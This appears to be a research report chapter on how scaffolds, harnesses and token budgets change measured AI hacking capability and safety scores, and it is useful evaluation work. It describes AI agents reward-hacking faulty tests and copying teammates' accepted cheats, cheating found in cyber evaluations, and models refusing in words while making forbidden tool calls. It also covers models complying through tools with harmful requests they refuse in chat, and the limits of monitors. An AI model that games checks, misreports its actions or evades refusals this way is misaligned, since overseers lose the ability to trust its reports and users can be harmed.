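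An attacker also can't always try again. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can start over as often as they like, but someone guessing passwords on a login page may be locked out. Wei and colleagues found that a small budget led to much less improvement when the attacker had only one chance.

The model was small and the puzzles were easy, so the 40% figure does not carry over to a model like GPT-6 Astra. The study's criticism of other tests is more lasting. None of the seven earlier evaluations it compared, including OpenAI's for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, let the model revise its instructions or redesign its workflow, both of which an attacker could easily try.

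### How a harness upset a ranking

The consulting firm Booz Allen found a much larger effect in September 2026, when it ranked nine American and nine Chinese models by how well they could break into a defended network. According to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026), each model had its own machine and issued commands one at a time, without a menu of tools or supporting software. Only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. Booz Allen then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, and that model matched Mythos.

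The ranking of models without the harness was therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the model ranked 15th. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk" and that the real unit of cyber risk is increasingly the full system. This is good evidence that testing a model alone misses part of the risk, but it doesn't show that the weights are unimportant, since Mythos finished without the harness and 17 other models did not.

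The result probably overstates how much a developer's own tests would miss. Booz Allen deliberately started with almost no scaffolding, whereas OpenAI's and Google's frameworks call for suitable scaffolding in tests. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells cybersecurity services and its report urges the United States to speed up AI-driven attack and defence.

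### Commercial coding agents against simple loops

METR's comparison used a competent scaffold as its baseline. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete about half the time. For most of these measurements it uses one of two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. In Triframe, one subagent gives advice before each step, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

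Sceptics suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better, since Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned these products for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with one model from each company.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Commercial scaffold | How often the commercial scaffold came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
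| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The percentages come from bootstrapping, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the data. For Opus 4.5, each scaffold came out ahead in about half of the resamples. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex, if anything, but neither difference was statistically significant.

METR raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million to test whether it needed more, but the time horizon barely changed. Some failures seemed to occur because Codex and Claude Code were built to work alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

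METR's test does not rule out a moderate gain from scaffolding. Commenters on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, objected that OpenAI's models generally do better in Codex than in other scaffolds. METR had tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for Codex. METR doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling could matter for a model just below a threshold.

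The leading Terminal-Bench scores also suggest that good scaffolds perform similarly. In March 2026, the top five combinations of scaffold and model, which used three scaffolds and four models, all scored between 78% and 82%. But these scaffolds were all near the top of the leaderboard, so the narrow range doesn't show how a carelessly built one would perform.

### More tokens in the same scaffold

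Testers can also let the model work for longer without changing the scaffold. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models at UK AISI in one ReAct-style loop and compared their success at the budgets evaluators typically use with their success at larger ones.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
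|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already allow a lot of tokens. *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% when UK AISI raised the limit from only 1 million tokens to 10 million. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

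Letting a model submit more than one answer raised the software scores more, by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, counting the best answer in each run. Scoring the best answer is more relevant to attackers, who can usually see whether an attack has worked, than to customers who need the first answer to be right.

Hacking benefited more consistently from extra tokens. On UK AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The institute found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so if *B*₀ is the original budget and *B* the new one,

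success at *B* ≈ success at *B*₀ + *c* × log₂(*B*/*B*₀),

where *c* is the gain per doubling. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so *c* is roughly 5.4 points. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford.

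The scaffold explains part of this, because such long runs depended on compaction, in which software replaces older parts of the record with a summary so the model can keep going. UK AISI could not say exactly how much was due to the scaffold and how much to the model. But older models in the same type of scaffold levelled off sooner, which suggests that the ability to use a long run well comes largely from the model.

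UK AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a leading model can complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's. This time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sevenfold rise, or about 2.8 doublings, equals about 13 months of progress in models. The true figure is probably lower, because The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that later models substantially exceeded that trend.

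In UK AISI's data, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off long tasks first, such as a full attack on a company network.

### Separating the causes in the cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's results on its ranges improved quickly in 2026, but the models, budgets and networks all changed too. Some comparisons come close to isolating a single change.

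The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, gives the results for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers Zero Energy, the hardest range.

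| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | The Last Ones | No model finished until it had at least 30 million tokens |
| Model | The Last Ones | The earlier Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version 6 of 10 |
| Environment | The newer Mythos Preview | It finished 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower |
| Model | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol never finished, while both Astra models finished every completed run |

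The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview is weak evidence by itself. If they were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance over a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because no earlier model had completed Cooling Tower.

A larger token budget did not make up for a model's lack of ability. McFadyen and colleagues gave five models up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. The three models in between were still improving, so a tester who stopped early would have underestimated them most.

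Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
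| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence. The two models also differed greatly in cost, which the success rates don't show. If UK AISI had stopped every run at $200, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would still have succeeded, but fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's would have. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

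A real break-in would be harder in some ways. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. At a real company, defenders would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. These conditions matter less for comparing the three models, provided they all had the same advantages.

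Short tests can almost entirely miss the difference between the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on separate network attack challenges of 100% for Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, however, Astra always succeeded and Sol never did. The testers and setups were different, but small weaknesses add up over a long attack. An agent with a 94% chance of success at each of 32 steps, and no retries, would finish about 14% of the time (0.94³² ≈ 0.14).

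### Why a score is only a lower bound

A poor scaffold can make a capable model fail a test, so a model's score in one scaffold is only a lower bound on its score in the best possible one. Trivial faults can also lower the score, as in METR's comparison, where the scoring software at first rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI examined 6,390 records of its own tests and found problems including refusals and faulty use of tools, which lower a model's score whatever its ability.

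Testers can narrow the gap by raising the budget until the score stops improving. They have then found the model's limit only with that scaffold, since it might score higher with the same number of tokens in a different one. Booz Allen's 15th-ranked model might have levelled off at a low score no matter how many commands it could issue.

The lower bound also holds only if the successes are real. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats may get credit for an ability it lacks. A score on a cyber range is also not a lower bound for attacks on real companies, because the range may be easier, for example because of a setup error like the one in Zero Energy.

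### Whether the gain has shrunk

In 2023, tools and scaffolding seemed to bring out a lot of ability that models didn't show without them. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues surveyed post-training enhancements such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds. They estimated that most of these enhancements raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have.

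Elaborate scaffolds seem to add less now, at least for strong models on software tasks. METR has compared commercial coding agents with its own scaffolds several times since April 2025 and has not seen a major improvement. This is likely because developers now train models to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, which scaffolds once had to help them do. In Zero Energy, the models built and repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen before in its ranges. Models that can do this depend less on the tools a scaffold provides.

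The evidence is still indirect. A direct test would compare the same two scaffolds on dangerous tasks across several generations of models, with equal budgets. Booz Allen's result suggests that a harness can still greatly improve a weaker model's performance, so a developer shouldn't assume that a finding about Opus 4.5 applies to every model it sells.

UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Estimated progress in hacking over the past year was about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that tested each new model with the same small token budget would therefore underestimate both its latest model's capabilities and the speed of improvement.

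Rating a model only once is more reasonable if testers use a competent scaffold and the score has levelled off at a budget that serious attackers could afford, because a new coding agent on the same weights probably won't change the rating much. It is less reasonable if the score is still rising, because the rating then partly depends on when the testers stopped.

Such a rating can go out of date just because tokens get cheaper. In UK AISI's example, halving the price would let an attacker buy twice as many tokens for the same money, adding about 5.4 points with no change to the weights or the scaffold. Of the three frameworks, only Anthropic's provides a scheduled opportunity to account for cheaper tokens, through its regular Risk Reports.

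## How scaffolding changes a model's measured safety

Scaffolding can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals in chat, where the worst outcome is a harmful answer. When given tools, the same model may carry out a request it would have refused to discuss. Researchers have found this repeatedly since 2024, although some of the changes they measure occur because the scaffold alters the test.

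### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

*AgentHarm* (2024) tested agents on openly malicious tasks that take several steps. Many leading models carried out a large number of them without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training). An early study compared GPT-4o in chat with a browser agent built on it. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), attempts to get harmful behaviour succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time when testers simply asked the agent. A combination of attacks raised the agent's figure to 100%.

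Newer models still show the gap. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, reran the AgentHarm tasks on eight open-weight models, and refusals fell in all eight, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. They changed the setup one step at a time. The two models with the largest and smallest drops refused this often:

| Setup | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
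|---|---|---|
| Chat, no tools | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Instructions written for an agent, no tools | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| Tools visible, but the model told to reply in words | 55.1% | 87.1% |
| Tools visible, and the model told to use them | 9.6% | 78.0% |

Agent-style instructions made little difference by themselves. Refusals fell once the model could see the tools, even when it was told to reply in words. Some of that drop could come from the scoring, because an AI judge assessed the chat replies while a program checked for tool calls in the other runs.

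Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched chat and tool versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They used a program to check each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as fetching protected patient data. Of the harmful requests that five open-weight models refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the tool version.

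Command R 7B had the lowest figure because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe, so the low figure doesn't show that the model was careful. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt cut the figure for Gemma 3 27B from 25% to 3%, but for Qwen3-14B only from 63% to 39%. The same precaution in a product could therefore work well with one model and poorly with another.

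A model can refuse a request in its reply while carrying it out through a tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with mock tools. All six sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call. In one case, a model queried and exported protected data while replying that it had to follow data protection rules. In about a third of the 17,420 runs, the model was instructed to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and the mismatch still occurred in 219 of those runs. An assessor who read only the final replies would have marked those 219 runs as safe.

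### The same questions in four configurations

These studies concern harmful requests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examines whether safety scores of the kind developers publish in model cards still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. The study first appeared in March, and its October revision covers 60,112 scored responses.

| Configuration | How it works | Scored as safe |
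|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in a single call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons, can use a simple tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately, then combines the answers | 68.6% |

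The six models, all in their February 2026 versions, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras gave them four benchmarks:

- BBQ, which tests for social bias
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions
- a sycophancy test, in which a user states an opinion and the model may or may not go along with it
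- a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench, which checks that a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous

The first three are multiple-choice, so a program could score them. Refusals needed an AI judge, which Gringras blinded by removing signs of the scaffold and the model from each response. Gringras also registered the hypotheses and main analysis in advance, but the final study departed from the plan in some ways, such as adding a sixth model.

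With this many responses, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so Gringras added an equivalence test to check whether each difference was small enough to ignore, with the limit set in advance at 2 points. ReAct and multi-agent each lowered the average by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the limit. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions (1 / 0.073 ≈ 14).

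The average effects are small, but some individual effects are larger and run in opposite directions. The multi-agent critic raised the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 87.6%, but it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer.

The ReAct result is also weak evidence about commercial agents. The models' only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search over the question, so they couldn't send an email or delete a file, and they used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs. An agent could score the same as a chatbot on these benchmarks and still make the unsafe tool calls that Gupta and colleagues found.

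### Changes in behaviour and changes in the test

Much of the map-reduce loss was probably an artefact of how the model split multiple-choice questions into parts. At most 4% of the calls that answered the parts included any of the answer options. The final call had the options but had to work from answers mostly written without them.

In a follow-up with five models and 200 bias and truthfulness questions, Gringras put the options back into every call. Out of 1,000 answers, 854 were safe with no scaffold, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. The share of the loss recovered was therefore

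(784 − 681) / (854 − 681) ≈ 60%.

It ranged from none for Llama 4 to 91% for Opus 4.6. A company that sent multiple-choice decisions through such a scaffold would still experience the loss, but the loss isn't good evidence that the scaffold made the models more biased.

Question format can affect measured safety as much as the scaffold does. On matched sycophancy questions, models resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 on the open-ended ones. The scoring method changed along with the format, so the figures may overstate the difference in behavior. An evaluator who gave a chatbot multiple-choice questions and an agent open-ended ones could mistake this gap for an effect of the scaffold.

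Scoring problems also distorted some results. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by keyword, and switching to the AI judge overturned or weakened four of its five exploratory findings. In one, an apparent 14.2-point fall for DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, a program read the pronoun "I" as a choice of answer I. When Gringras fixed this error, the gap between two frameworks shrank from 48 points to 15.

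In other cases, the scaffold's instructions evidently did change how the models answered. Gringras kept the number of calls in each chain the same and varied only how insistently the scaffold told the model to look for bias. The mildest wording moved BBQ accuracy by no more than 4 points in any model. The strongest lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. When the passage contained the answer, the models chose "unknown" 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4%. The instructions made the models too cautious, which isn't the kind of failure a safety framework is meant to prevent.

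Llama 4 refused fewer unsafe prompts under map-reduce, a result that comes closer to dangerous behaviour. It refused 118 of 125 (94.4%) when asked directly and 104 (83.2%) under map-reduce. These prompts had no answer options, so lost options can't explain the drop. I suspect that splitting a request into parts made its purpose harder to recognise, as it would for a person who saw only one part.

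### A scorecard for each configuration

Gringras proposes that developers add a Scaffold Safety Scorecard to their model cards. Its main part is a grid with a row for each safety property and a column for each deployment configuration. For each configuration, it also gives the "number needed to harm", a measure borrowed from medicine, which here is the average number of questions it takes for the scaffold to cause one extra unsafe response. A methodology stamp records whether the evaluators registered their plan, blinded the scoring, checked the judge against another, and tried different ways of analysing the data.

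The sycophancy results show why it is useful to have separate columns, and a separate scorecard for each model. Each figure is the share of answers in which the model resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |
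| Average of all five models tested | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% |

On average, map-reduce seems to do nothing. In fact it made Opus 4.6 much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so.

The scorecard deliberately has no overall score. Gringras estimated how reliably a combined score would rank the models and got 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to give a developer a good basis for a release decision.

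For Heron, the columns could be the chat window, the coding agent and the always-on assistant, and an empty column would show that nobody had tested that product. OpenAI's comparison of Astra in the dots and Codex harnesses was a small version of this. The number needed to harm is less suited to safety frameworks, because it counts every failure equally, while the frameworks focus on rare failures that do enormous damage. A few hundred questions can't measure those. Gringras describes adoption by AI companies as a future stage.

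### Cheating that spreads between agents

All of these tests examine one agent, or a few copies of a model working on one question. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when agents can see one another's work. It includes 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. In team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the code had passed an automatic check.

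| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A third of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence.

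To see whether one cheat could spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended on the task.

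A test that gave one agent only the task would have found the 7% rate and missed all of this. Suppose a developer measured that rate and then put 16 agents on a team. If they acted independently, the chance that at least one would cheat is

1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69%,

and the developer would expect about one cheat in all (16 × 0.07 ≈ 1.1). Once an automatic check had accepted that cheat, though, most of the other agents would probably copy it. Nothing in the weights would have changed.

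Testers don't always need a real team of agents to find this. In many of the experiments, Vaid gave a single live agent a record that already contained a cheat, which any developer could do cheaply. But measuring how far cheating spreads requires many agents working at once.

The numbers shouldn't be applied to every model or task, because GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for about 80% of the agents, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the other agents it works with.

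Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest agent used the team chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted it.

### Whether the frameworks cover this kind of harm

Most of the harms in these studies are far less severe than those the three frameworks address. None of the three companies sets a threshold for bias, sycophancy or cheating on a programming test, so a developer could follow its framework without running any of these experiments.

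The findings still matter for the part of a framework that covers safeguards. OpenAI lets a Safeguards Report rely partly on the argument that a model reliably refuses dangerous requests. Evidence from chat is weak support for that argument when the same weights run as an agent. The gap between chat and agent may be smaller for requests about weapons, which the refusal studies didn't cover, because developers train and monitor much more heavily for them. A developer would have to test the agent itself to find out.

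Anthropic's case for its internal use of AI relies partly on monitors catching at least one of a misaligned model's many attempts. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw those cheats cheated anyway. Catching one attempt is therefore not enough if other agents can still see it and continue cheating. The July breach at Hugging Face also began with agents sharing ways to pass a test, so behavior that looks minor in a coding exercise can lead to serious harm when the agents are more capable.

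### How many agent products publish their own safety tests

Few companies publish safety tests of the agents they sell. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, before OpenAI launched dots. It found agent-specific system cards for only four: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

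Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and gave no information about outside testing for 23. They reported scores on capability benchmarks for nine. According to the project's website, AI Agent Index, only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy came with any published safety evaluation of the agent's behaviour.

Some companies may have run tests and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

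Almost all of the 30 agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, often inside another company's product. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is one of the most autonomous, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it. The underlying model's developer may have tested that model thoroughly under its own framework, but Perplexity chooses Comet's tools, its permissions and the points at which it must stop and ask the user.
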